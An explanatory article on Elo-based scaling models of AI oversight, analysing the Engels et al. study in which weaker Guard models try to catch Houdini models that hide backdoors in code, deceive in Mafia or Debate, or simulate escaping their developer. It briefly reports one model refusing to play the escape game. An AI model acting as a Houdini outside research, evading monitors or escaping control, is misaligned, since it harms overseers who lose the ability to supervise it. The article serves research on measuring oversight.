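# Elo-based scaling models of AI oversight across capability gaps

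## Why researchers tried to put a number on oversight

Scalable oversight is any method by which a weaker overseer, human or AI, supervises a stronger AI system. Elo-based scaling models are meant to estimate how often such supervision would succeed, using the rating system from competitive chess. Researchers have language models play games in which one side tries to defeat supervision and the other tries to prevent this. They rate both sides from the results and calculate how the overseer's chances change as its opponent becomes more capable. The approach comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and two other MIT researchers.

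Developers train language models partly on human judgment. People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that the feedback has to stay accurate even after AI passes expert level on important tasks, which is when unaided human judgment becomes least reliable. There is some evidence that help from an AI can partly make up for the limits of human judgment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult tasks while chatting with an assistant they knew was unreliable. The pairs did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than the people alone.

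Researchers have proposed many ways to use AI to help oversee AI. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that each debater will expose the other's errors. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own work for a human to check. In recursive reward modelling, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises it, models that predict human preferences provide feedback for training other models, and increasingly capable versions help train increasingly powerful AI.

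Several long-term safety plans depend on an idea in that last proposal. People could supervise a system somewhat stronger than themselves and, once they trusted it, use it to supervise the next, so they would not need to supervise a vastly superhuman system directly. Engels and colleagues call such a chain nested scalable oversight (NSO). They note that Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework discusses the same idea under the name bootstrapping. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build a roughly human-level automated researcher that would help oversee more capable models. No overseer in the chain faces a very large difference in ability, but every handover has to succeed, so anyone relying on the plan needs to know how likely a single handover is to fail.

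### Borrowing a standard from aviation and nuclear power

Engels and colleagues observed in 2025 that most guarantees about nested scalable oversight (NSO) had been qualitative. Researchers had argued that a scheme was plausible without estimating how often it would fail. Experts also disagreed too widely about the risk of losing control of powerful AI for their opinions to be easy to act on. Engels and colleagues contrast Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who puts the chance near zero, with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who puts it at 10 to 20 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who considers loss of control the default outcome.

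Engels and colleagues contrast this with two industries that have numerical safety limits. According to them, the United States requires civilian aircraft to have a fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour (one in 100,000) and nuclear reactors to keep core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year (one in 10,000).

Both figures are real, but "requires" is too strong. The source cited for aviation is *Aviation Safety* (2023), a progress report from the US Department of Transportation. It lists a target of no more than 0.94 fatal accidents (not deaths) per 100,000 flight hours, for general aviation only, which is mostly private flying. For airlines, the department measures fatalities per 100 million persons on board, with a target of 4.9 for that year.

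According to a staff paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997), an advisory committee proposed the nuclear figure, 10⁻⁴ per reactor year, as a "subsidiary" objective in 1987, after the commission had published safety goals with no number for core damage. Engels and colleagues cite a later staff proposal, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), whose draft text states that the safety goals "are not limits, but goals". Three months later, *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2001) recorded that the commission had declined to issue that draft.

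The comparison with aviation and nuclear power largely holds, because regulators in both industries set a target level of failure and then check performance against it. Nuclear power is the closer parallel to AI oversight. Aviation officials can count accidents, and they recorded 81 fatal ones in general aviation in the six months to March 2023. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for counts to be much use, so engineers estimate their probability from models. Travers's draft treats the resulting objectives as "aiming points or numerical benchmarks of performance" because the uncertainties are sizeable. An estimate of how often humans would fail to control a superhuman AI also has to come from a model, because no such systems have been observed, and it deserves at least as much caution.

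The units also differ. The two thresholds are rates per hour or per year, while a game gives a chance of failure per contest, so comparing them requires knowing how often the contests take place.

### Guard, Houdini and the rating formula

To get a failure probability, Engels and colleagues represent supervision as an oversight game with a definite winner. One player, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight. The other, the Guard, tries to detect or stop it, and is usually the weaker model. The study uses four games. In Mafia, a party game, villagers look for a hidden killer among them. In Debate, the debaters are Houdinis and the judge is the Guard. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard reviews it. Wargames simulates an AI's attempt to escape from its developer. The Houdinis misbehave because their instructions tell them to. The Guard's probability of winning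 is averaged over many plays, which differ in their starting material, such as the debate question, and in the randomness of the models' output.

A win rate describes only one pairing. Elo ratings condense all the pairings into a number for each player, set so that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one player beats the other. If E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

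p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave each prediction unchanged, so a rating means nothing on its own. The 400 and the base of 10 in the formula are conventions from chess, chosen so that a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one.

| Points by which the Guard trails | Guard's chance of winning | Odds in the Houdini's favour |
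|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 36% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 24% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 9% | 10 to 1 |

The industrial thresholds would be demanding under this formula, because each further factor of ten in the odds requires another 400 points. A Guard would have to be rated about 1,600 points above the Houdini to lose only one game in 10,000, and about 2,000 points above it to lose only one in 100,000. A weaker overseer could reach those margins only if the game were tilted very heavily in its favour.

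The ratings in the formula are domain Elo ratings, which measure skill at one game in one role, so every model has two per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. As a separate measure of overall capability, the study uses general Elo from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers without reference to any oversight task. The 14 models range from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta with a general Elo of 1103, to OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o at 1377.

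The capability gap is the Houdini's general Elo minus the Guard's. The widest gap the study could test was 274 points, with Llama 3.2 3B guarding against ChatGPT-4o. On the general Elo scale, a gap of that size means voters would prefer ChatGPT-4o's answer about 83 percent of the time. This is not its chance of escaping Llama's supervision, which depends on domain Elo, the measure of playing strength in a particular game. The same capability gap can produce a large difference in domain Elo in one game and a small one in another, and most of the study's work is estimating this relationship.

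### Earlier ratings of debaters and deceivers

Oversight researchers were already using Elo ratings, mostly to measure persuasion. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue over reading-comprehension questions before a judge who could not see the story. They used the Elo formula to rate 20 debater set-ups, built from four language models, by how often the judge chose the answer each was defending. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with higher-rated debaters, because more persuasive debaters gained more from defending the correct answer.

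Kenton and colleagues then tried this with five debaters on a wider set of tasks that included mathematics and logic. Stronger debaters again tended to raise the judge's accuracy, but only marginally, and they suspect that the stronger result Khan's group got earlier on a reading test may not carry over well to other tasks. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) continues the practice by rating debaters in a round-robin, with separate ratings for arguing with and against the model's own prior view.

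These experiments use the judge's decisions to rate the debaters, but they don't rate the judge, who is the overseer. The ratings therefore can't show what happens when the overseer improves too. Engels and colleagues rate the judge as a player as well.

The nearest precedent for rating both sides is *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), posted in April, the same month as the MIT study. *Among Us* has models play a text version of the video game of that name, in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being identified. Each model received a deception rating for its play as an impostor and a detection rating for its play as a crewmate. In 810 games with 11 models, the frontier models were much better than the others at deceiving but about equal to them at detecting. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report a similar pattern in a later version with 18 models, where those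 trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were comparatively much better at producing deception than at detecting it.

If that held generally, each new generation of models would favour the deceiver, which would be bad for oversight. The Mafia results of Engels and colleagues suggest the opposite, even though the two games are of the same kind, so the choice of game and models evidently matters a good deal. The MIT study built on role-specific ratings by fitting a curve between each rating and general capability, then using those curves to predict how oversight would fare at chosen capability gaps.

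### Publication and reception

Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark first posted *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* in April 2025, revised it in May and October, and presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. In the conference abstract, the predicted success rates for oversight at a 400-point capability gap range from 9.4 percent for Wargames to 51.7 percent for Debate. Even the highest rate implies that oversight fails in nearly half of all attempts, far more often than one in 10,000.

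An early reader took more comfort from the paper than those figures suggest. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 411*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, called the results "slightly reassuring" and concluded that a weak guard can supervise a genius if it is allowed many more actions than the genius. The study does not show this, though it may well be true. Its model has no term for the number of actions either side takes, and its "steps" of oversight are handovers from one overseer to a stronger one. The same issue of the newsletter described how AI companies had been gaming Chatbot Arena, from which the study took its measure of general capability.

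Later work on oversight has cited the paper more for its question than for its numbers. For instance, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as a study of how oversight scales with the capability gap, separate from proposals for particular methods.

The inference from game results to a forecast runs as follows:

1. Play every Guard against every Houdini many times, and convert the win rates into domain Elo ratings.
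2. Fit a curve that relates domain Elo to general Elo, separately for each role.
3. Do this for all four games, to find how much Guards and Houdinis each gain from general capability.
4. Divide a wide capability gap into narrower steps, take the ratings for each step from the curves, and multiply the chances of success.
5. Find the number of steps that gives the highest chance, and report the success rate at a gap of 400 points.
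6. Assume that a model which has come through oversight can be trusted to oversee the next.
7. Assume that the curves continue beyond the strongest models in the experiments.

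## Turning win rates into guard and adversary ratings

To rate the players of a game, Engels and colleagues run every model as Guard against every model as Houdini, including itself. They record the results in a square matrix, where the entry P_ij is the fraction of games in which Guard i beat Houdini j. In a post about the work, they describe 15 models and 15-by-15 matrices but list only 14 models, which would make 196 pairings. Wargames has 13 players because Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refused to take part. Each of its 169 pairings played 50 games, for a total of 8,450.

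In a chess table, if A beats B in 70 percent of decisive games, B must beat A in the other 30 percent. Here, Llama guarding against ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o guarding against Llama are separate sets of games, so their win rates need not add up to 100 percent. The table therefore holds twice as much information as a chess table of the same size. The fit has to summarise these 196 win rates in 28 ratings, a guard rating and an adversary rating for each model.

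### Choosing the ratings

Given any set of 28 ratings, the Elo formula predicts a win rate for each pairing. The fit looks for the set with the lowest cross-entropy, a penalty for predicted probabilities that don't match the results. If P is the observed win rate in a pairing and p the predicted one, the penalty is

−[P ln p + (1 − P) ln(1 − p)]

If a Guard won 80 percent of its games against some Houdini, a prediction of 80 percent has a penalty of 0.50, the lowest possible for that pairing. The penalty rises to 0.69 for a prediction of 50 percent and to 0.93 for a prediction of 99 percent, which implies only a 1 percent chance of a Guard loss when the Guard lost a fifth of the games. The fit adds up the penalties for all pairings. If every pairing played the same number of games, the ratings with the lowest total are also the ones that make the observed results most probable.

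Engels and colleagues find these ratings with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimisation routine. It starts from a guess and repeatedly moves the ratings in a direction that lowers the total penalty, using its recent steps to estimate how the penalty curves. It stops when no small change lowers the penalty further. The choice of routine matters little because only one set of ratings fits best. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that this is true even when the players break Elo's assumptions.

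Fitting all the games together also yields ratings that don't depend on the order of the games or on an adjustment size. The usual chess procedure adjusts two players' ratings after each game, and *Elo Uncovered* (2023), which examines such ratings for language models, warns that both factors can change the results.

When the total penalty is lowest, each player's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. The ratings therefore depend only on the observed averages. Two Guards with the same average get the same rating, even if they beat different opponents. The row and column averages of a 14-by-14 matrix contain 27 independent numbers. The matrix's remaining 169 independent numbers don't affect the ratings, but they could show how well the ratings describe the games.

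The study estimates error bars with a bootstrap, which draws a new data set at random from the original results, allowing repeats, and fits the ratings again. The spread of each rating over 200 rounds shows how much it could vary by chance. Fifty games between equal players give their rating difference with a standard error of about 49 points. A Guard in Wargames plays 650 games in total, which would reduce the standard error to roughly 14 points if its opponents' ratings were known exactly. The bootstrap can't show whether the rating formula suits the game. If it doesn't, more games would narrow the error bars without correcting the poor fit.

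### Why Guards and Houdinis share a scale

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating in a game doesn't change the fit. A rating of 1,200 in Mafia therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1,200 in Debate.

Guards and Houdinis can share one rating scale because every oversight game is between a Guard and a Houdini. Adding 100 points to the Guards alone would raise their predicted win rates, turning a 50 percent chance into 64 percent, and the predictions would no longer match the results. If Guards played only Guards and Houdinis played only Houdinis, the same change would not affect any prediction, and the two groups would need separate scales. The games measure the rating difference between a Guard and a Houdini directly, but the difference between two Guards only through the opponents they share.

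The forecasts depend on putting Guard and Houdini ratings on a shared scale. If a model's Guard rating is 100 points above its Houdini rating, the formula predicts that it would catch a copy of itself 64 percent of the time. Without a shared scale, nobody could tell from the ratings which side a game favours when the players are equally capable.

### What a single rating per role assumes

Suppose Guard A beats Houdini X in 80 percent of games and Houdini Y in 60 percent, and Guard B beats X in 50 percent. These three win rates determine all four ratings, up to the free constant, and therefore the predicted win rate for B against Y.

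| | Houdini X (rated 0) | Houdini Y (rated 170) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A (rated 241) | 80%, observed | 60%, observed |
| Guard B (rated 0) | 50%, observed | 27%, implied |

The calculation is easiest in odds. Guard A's odds of winning are 4 to 1 against X and 1.5 to 1 against Y, so facing Y instead of X multiplies its odds by 0.375. Elo assumes that the same factor applies to every Guard. Guard B has even odds against X, so Elo predicts odds of 0.375 to 1 against Y, a win rate of 27 percent. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, call this assumption additivity, because multiplying odds means adding their logarithms.

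Statisticians call any other result an interaction, meaning that the outcome depends on the particular pairing as well as on each player's strength. If Guard B beat Y half the time, the best fit would predict win rates of 75 and 65 percent for Guard A, and 55 and 45 percent for Guard B. Every prediction would be wrong by about five percentage points, although every player's average would be exactly right.

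Larger errors are possible when Guards have different strengths. For example, Guard A might be good at noticing contradictions and Guard B at noticing evasive answers, while Houdini X tends to contradict itself and Houdini Y tends to evade. Guard A might then beat X 90 percent of the time and Y 10 percent, with the reverse for Guard B. All four players average 50 percent, so Elo gives them the same rating and predicts a 50 percent win rate in every pairing, although each Guard's actual rate is either 90 or 10 percent. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) attributes such patterns to players having several features, with different features deciding different match-ups.

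The best-known example of intransitivity is rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. Guards never play each other, so they can't form such a loop. The equivalent in an oversight game is a pair of Guards whose ranking reverses when the opponent changes.

Elo can also misrank players when their order is perfectly consistent. Bertrand and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, while player 2 almost always beats player 3. Elo can rate player 2 highest because its many wins over player 3 raise its average. A Guard that almost always beats weak adversaries could likewise get a higher rating than one that does better against the strong adversaries people worry about most.

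Hamilton and colleagues prove that when additivity fails, the final ratings depend on how often each pair plays. A full round-robin removes the effect of an uneven schedule, but the ratings still depend on which opponents are in the pool. In the two-specialist example, Guard A would be rated 763 points above Guard B if X were the only opponent, and 763 points below if Y were. In the MIT study, 11 of the 14 listed models came from Google or Meta, so a Guard's rating mostly reflects how well it handles those two companies' models.

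### Evidence on how well Elo holds up

Elo requires strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that language models violate, at least when they state preferences. If someone usually prefers A to B and B to C, the condition requires them to prefer A to C at least as often as the more frequent of those two preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as Elo, always satisfies this condition, according to the statistical review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012). *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in every language model and data set tested, and sampling noise could not explain them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in the verdicts of Llama 3 models that compared answers.

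Judging and playing are different skills, so these findings apply mainly to Debate, where the Guard is a language model that chooses between two answers. They are weak evidence about Mafia or Wargames.

Elo can predict well even when its assumptions are false. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that real games generally don't fit the Elo model, yet Elo and similar rating systems predicted the next result better than more complex systems in chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft. But when Bertrand and colleagues hid 20 percent of the match-ups in a range of games and predicted them from the rest, a system with two numbers per player generally did better than Elo. Its advantage was clearest in games with strong cycles, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields.

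The amount of data per pairing may explain part of the disagreement. A simple model has few parameters, so it fits less noise, which helps when most pairs have met only a few times. The oversight matrices cover every pairing with 50 games each, which may be enough data to support a richer model. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) offers a model that describes the whole table of win probabilities with a small number of underlying factors and allows for cycles.

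In their text, Engels and colleagues report neither residuals (the differences between observed and predicted win rates) nor predictions for pairings left out of the fit. They could check both using the games already played. To test predictions, they could leave out a fifth of the pairings (about 39 of 196), fit the ratings to the rest and predict the missing results. If two equal players played 50 games, chance alone would cause a typical error of about seven percentage points. Errors well above that would point to interactions.

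Pairings of weak Guards with strong Houdinis deserve the closest look because the forecasts are about wide capability gaps. Interactions unrelated to the gap would scatter the ratings but probably leave the overall trend intact. If weak Guards consistently did worse against strong Houdinis than their ratings imply, the forecasts would be too optimistic at wide gaps, where the danger is greatest.

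### Perfect records

A win rate of 0 or 100 percent corresponds to infinite odds, which no finite rating difference can produce. Cross-entropy still works for an isolated case because the player's other results keep its rating finite, and Bertrand and colleagues use it in their own fits for this reason. But if a Guard beats every Houdini in every game, raising its rating always improves the fit, so the published rating depends on where the optimiser stops or on a limit the researchers set.

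A single perfect score is weak evidence of the true odds. A Guard with a 6 percent chance of winning each game would lose 50 in a row about one time in 22. That Guard trails by 478 Elo points, but one trailing by 1,200 would almost certainly get the same score. Bootstrapping estimates zero uncertainty here, because resampling 50 losses always gives 50 losses.

The same applies to a Guard that wins all 50 games, because 50 games are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100 from one in 10,000, the figure that Engels and colleagues borrowed from nuclear safety. Any forecast of such low rates has to rely on the shape of the Elo curve.

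### The guessing floor

A Debate judge that picks between two answers at random is right half the time, however good the debaters are. The Elo formula has no such floor and predicts that a judge trailing by 800 points will be right only 1 percent of the time.

Exam designers have a standard remedy for the same problem, since pupils can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. Item response theory, the statistics of test scoring, adds a guessing parameter c, the success rate of someone with no skill at all. Added to the Elo formula, it gives

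p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

For a choice between two answers, c is 0.5. The correction greatly changes what a given accuracy says about the judge's rating.

| Judge's accuracy | Judge's lead over debaters, plain Elo | Judge's lead with a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | −676 |
| 55% | 35 | −382 |
| 75% | 191 | 0 |
| 90% | 382 | 241 |

Plain Elo rates a judge that is right 55 percent of the time slightly above the debaters, even though that judge barely beats a coin flip. It also understates the differences between judges. Going from 55 to 90 percent accuracy takes 347 points on the plain scale and 623 with the floor, so leaving the floor out makes judges appear to gain less from general capability than they do.

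Plain Elo can make oversight seem either worse or better than it is. At very wide gaps, it predicts accuracy far below what guessing would achieve. It also makes 50 percent look like an even contest, when a judge at that level provides no oversight. The 51.7 percent forecast for Debate is close to what a coin flip would score in a single debate.

A guessing parameter would be only a partial fix, because a formula with a fixed floor of 50 percent can't represent a judge who does worse than chance. This can happen in a debate when a persuasive debater is wrong, whereas in an exam no one argues with the test taker. Before adopting the parameter, researchers would need to check whether any judges fell clearly below 50 percent.

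Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a random judge scores 50 percent in Debate, but say that random players would almost never win the other games. This appears to be wrong for Mafia. The game starts with five villagers and one Mafia player, and the villagers lose once only one of them is left with the killer. If the first killing comes before the first vote, random voting has a 1/5 chance of removing the Mafia player in the first vote and, if that fails, a 1/3 chance in the second, so the villagers win 47 percent of the time. If the vote comes first, they win 38 percent of the time. A more skilful Mafia player could not lower these figures by arguing, because random voters ignore the discussion.

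In Backdoor Code, the floor on the Guard's win rate depends on the Houdini it faces. The Houdini must produce a flawed program that still passes the original tests, and if it fails, the Guard wins without having to detect anything. Against a Houdini that succeeds 40 percent of the time, even a Guard that approves every program wins 60 percent of its games. The formula would therefore need a separate floor for each Houdini, based on how often it succeeds, instead of one guessing parameter for the whole game.

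## Relating skill at one game to general capability

The ratings describe only the models that played. To predict how other models would do, Engels and colleagues need a rule that converts general capability into skill at a particular game. They plot each model's domain Elo against its general Elo and fit a curve called the Double ReLU, with separate curves for Guards and Houdinis. If g is a model's general Elo, its domain Elo is

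E(g) = E_low + α [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function used in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. When general Elo is at or below g₁, both ReLU terms are zero and the rating stays at E_low. Between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises by α points for every point of general Elo. Above g₂, the two terms grow at the same rate, so their difference stays constant and the rating stays at a higher level, E_high.

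The lower plateau represents models too weak to play. Engels and colleagues give the example of a toddler who can't make legal chess moves. A player who never wins has no finite rating, so in practice the models on this plateau still win occasionally, perhaps because their opponents also blunder. The upper plateau represents models that already play as well as the game allows. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, and extra intelligence would not help either of them. Between the plateaus, Engels and colleagues assume a straight line for simplicity, but accept that the true relationship may be curved.

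The slope α (m_G for Guards and m_H for Houdinis) equals (E_high − E_low) / (g₂ − g₁). With a slope of 0.5, a Guard that gains 200 points of general Elo gains 100 points in the game, which raises its chance of beating an evenly matched Houdini from 50 to 64 percent. With a slope of 2, the same improvement adds 400 points in the game and raises the chance to 91 percent. With a slope of zero, general capability has no effect on skill at the game.

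For oversight, the relative size of the two slopes matters most. If m_G is 1 and m_H is 0.5, and both sides gain 200 points of general Elo, the Guard's Elo in the game rises by 100 points relative to the Houdini's. If the slopes are swapped, it falls by 100 points relative to the Houdini's. The four oversight games differ in which side has the steeper slope.

### Choosing among four curves

A set of models may cover only part of the curve. If every model can play and none plays perfectly, a straight line is enough. Engels and colleagues therefore fit four candidates: a straight line (two parameters), a line with a lower plateau (three), a line with an upper plateau (three) and the full Double ReLU (four). They keep the one with the lowest value of the Akaike information criterion,

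AIC = 2(k − ln L)

where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed ratings are under the fitted curve. More parameters always allow a fit at least as close, even if they only follow noise. Under AIC, an extra parameter is worth having only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than e, about 2.7.

With 14 models, this criterion is easy to meet. If the ratings scatter normally around the curve, meeting it requires a specific reduction in squared error. Statisticians often use a corrected version, AICc, for small samples, which requires a considerably larger reduction.

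| Curve | Parameters | Reduction in squared error needed to beat a straight line, AIC | With AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plateau | 3 | 13% | 21% |
| Double ReLU | 4 | 25% | 41% |

One or two unusual models could reduce the error by 13 percent. Even with plentiful data, AIC selects a curve with one unnecessary parameter about 16 percent of the time. The risk is probably higher here, because the fit can place the bend wherever it best matches the noise and can try two kinds of single plateau.

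Whether the fitted curve has an upper plateau greatly affects predictions for stronger models. Engels and colleagues list only three models with a general Elo above 1300: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. A plateau starting there would be based on those three. If one curve levelled off at a general Elo of 1340 and another kept rising with a slope of 1, they would differ by at most 37 points for the models tested, but by 400 points for a model rated 1740, a tenfold difference in the odds of winning. Refitting the curves with each model left out in turn would show how much the choice between them depends on a single model.

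AIC also only compares the candidates with one another. If the true relationship were a gentle S-shape, AIC would still select one of the four, and its value would not show that all four were wrong.

Papers on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from quantities such as its size, often report such choices poorly. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed 51 of these papers and found that 28 described their curve-fitting methods and 19 provided their analysis code. Engels and colleagues describe their method and provide their code, so other researchers can check the selection.

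### A game with a known best strategy

Engels and colleagues first tried the Double ReLU on the game Counting-to-21. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four consecutive numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. Each model received a description of the game and wrote a program to play it, rather than playing move by move itself. The researchers then ran the programs against each other.

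The first player can always win. A player who stops at 16 can guarantee a win, because the opponent must then stop between 17 and 20, which leaves 21 within reach. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning places to stop. The first player should therefore start by saying only "1", and on each later turn say enough numbers to make five together with the opponent's last turn. If the first player makes a mistake, the second player can take over this strategy. A first player who moves at random has only a 1 in 256 chance of reaching 16 against a perfect opponent, since they must pick the one right move out of four on four turns.

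As predicted, ratings were flat among the weakest models, which often broke the rules, then rose roughly in a straight line, and levelled off among the strongest, which reliably used the winning strategy. Among the strongest models, ratings were higher for playing first than for playing second, as they mathematically must be, but the size of the difference means little because a perfect record has no finite rating.

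Some of the weaker models had first-player ratings far from the curve. Engels and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena may be an inaccurate measure of general capability, because some models write answers that people like without being more intelligent. This is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any point that misses the curve. Testing it would require a second measure of capability.

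Counting-to-21 shows that the method can find plateaus in a game that must have them, but it gives much less reason to expect plateaus in oversight. The strategy described above is provably optimal, so researchers can confirm that a model on the upper plateau is playing perfectly. Nobody knows what perfect detection of deception would look like, so if Guards stopped improving in an oversight game, they might have reached a true limit, or the models tested might share a weakness that later models will lack.

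The straight middle section may not carry over either. Counting-to-21 depends on a single trick, so the rise may mostly reflect how often models discover it. The trick also helps both players, so their ratings would naturally level off at similar capability. But a Guard and a Houdini need different skills, and one could keep improving long after the other has stopped.

### What Chatbot Arena measures

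The horizontal axis of every curve uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts and vote on the answers without knowing which models wrote them. The prompts are varied and new ones arrive daily, so the ratings are harder to saturate than scores on a fixed exam. But the ratings measure visitors' preferences, which depend on presentation as well as substance. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, published an additional ranking that adjusts for the length of answers and their use of headings, bold text and lists.

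Developers can take advantage of such preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its new Llama 4 model in the Arena. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison (2025)). Llama 4 is not among the 14 models in the MIT study, but the episode shows that an Arena rating can rise for reasons other than general capability.

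Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, based on two million votes and 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

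Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability, because each score is partly luck. The size of this effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These figures conflict, since testing more versions should bring a larger gain. Arena, the site's operator, replied that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

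What varies between versions explains much of this disagreement. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5. That is close to the noise expected from 3,000 votes on identical models. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27, which requires real differences in how much voters like them. Scoring the best version again with new votes would remove only the part of its gain that came from luck.

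Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. This is a fair defence for a site that ranks models by popularity, but it is less convincing for a measure of general capability, because the version voters like best may not be the most capable. Willison complained that the operators skipped over this selection of the best version in their first response, though he considered it the most interesting point in the paper.

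In a small experiment on the live site, Singh and colleagues also tested two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. The objection is sound, and the difference between the copies is ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

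Developers can also train on Arena conversations. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the gain is weak evidence about the Arena itself. The result still suggests that training can improve performance on one style of question without much improving general ability. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of the site's data went to Google and OpenAI, which made the three highest-rated models in the MIT study.

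### What errors in the yardstick do to the slopes

Random errors on the horizontal axis make a fitted line too shallow. The 14 general Elo ratings have a standard deviation of about 81 points. If errors unrelated to capability had a standard deviation of 11 points, the slope would be about 2 percent too low. If their standard deviation were 40 points, the slope would be about 25 percent too low.

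Guards and Houdinis share the same horizontal axis, so random errors in that axis would flatten both lines in the same proportion. The finding that one side gains more than the other would probably still hold. A forecast for a specific capability gap is more sensitive to these errors, because it multiplies the slopes by the size of the gap.

Systematic errors in Arena ratings could be worse. If companies with the most Arena data have inflated ratings, the strongest models appear further ahead than they are. Skill at a game would then seem to rise more slowly with general Elo than it does, and the curve might appear to level off even though the models' real ability had not.

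### Later changes and two alternatives

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of a model privately. The published score of a model tested this way now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and adjusts its calculation because some models appear more often than others. It released its ranking software as open source in February 2026. It reports a range of possible ranks beside each score, which makes close results easier to recognise.

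Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since 12 May 2026 the ratings have also included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into contests between two models. These chats tend to have longer, harder prompts and involve more programming. The operators found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The ratings are now corrected for both biases.

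A general Elo from late 2026 measures something slightly different from one published in April 2025. Researchers adding newer models to the MIT curves should take all the ratings from one date. Even then, a model retired in 2025 may never have been compared directly with a 2026 model, so the gap between their ratings would depend on a chain of shared opponents.

One alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) instead of using votes. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness, so it can compare models that took different tests. An oversight game could in principle be added as another benchmark. Using the index would reduce the influence of writing style, but developers can train for benchmarks too, and the result depends on which benchmarks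 Epoch includes. Its points also differ from Elo points, so researchers would have to recalculate the slopes and could not reuse a 400-point Elo gap.

Another option is Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026. It ranks models on real tasks they carry out with tools, using signals such as users' disapproval and repeated attempts. These tasks are closer than single chat answers to the work overseers will need to supervise. But the measures are still unsettled. Arena redefined two of them within two weeks in autumn 2026, and many models' positions shifted after the second change.

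### Whether oversight skill follows general capability

A better measure of general capability would not help much if oversight were largely a separate skill. The *Among Us* ratings give some reason to think it might be, since frontier models stood out at deceiving but not at detecting deception. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides more recent evidence by testing whether one model can stop another from making a costly mistake.

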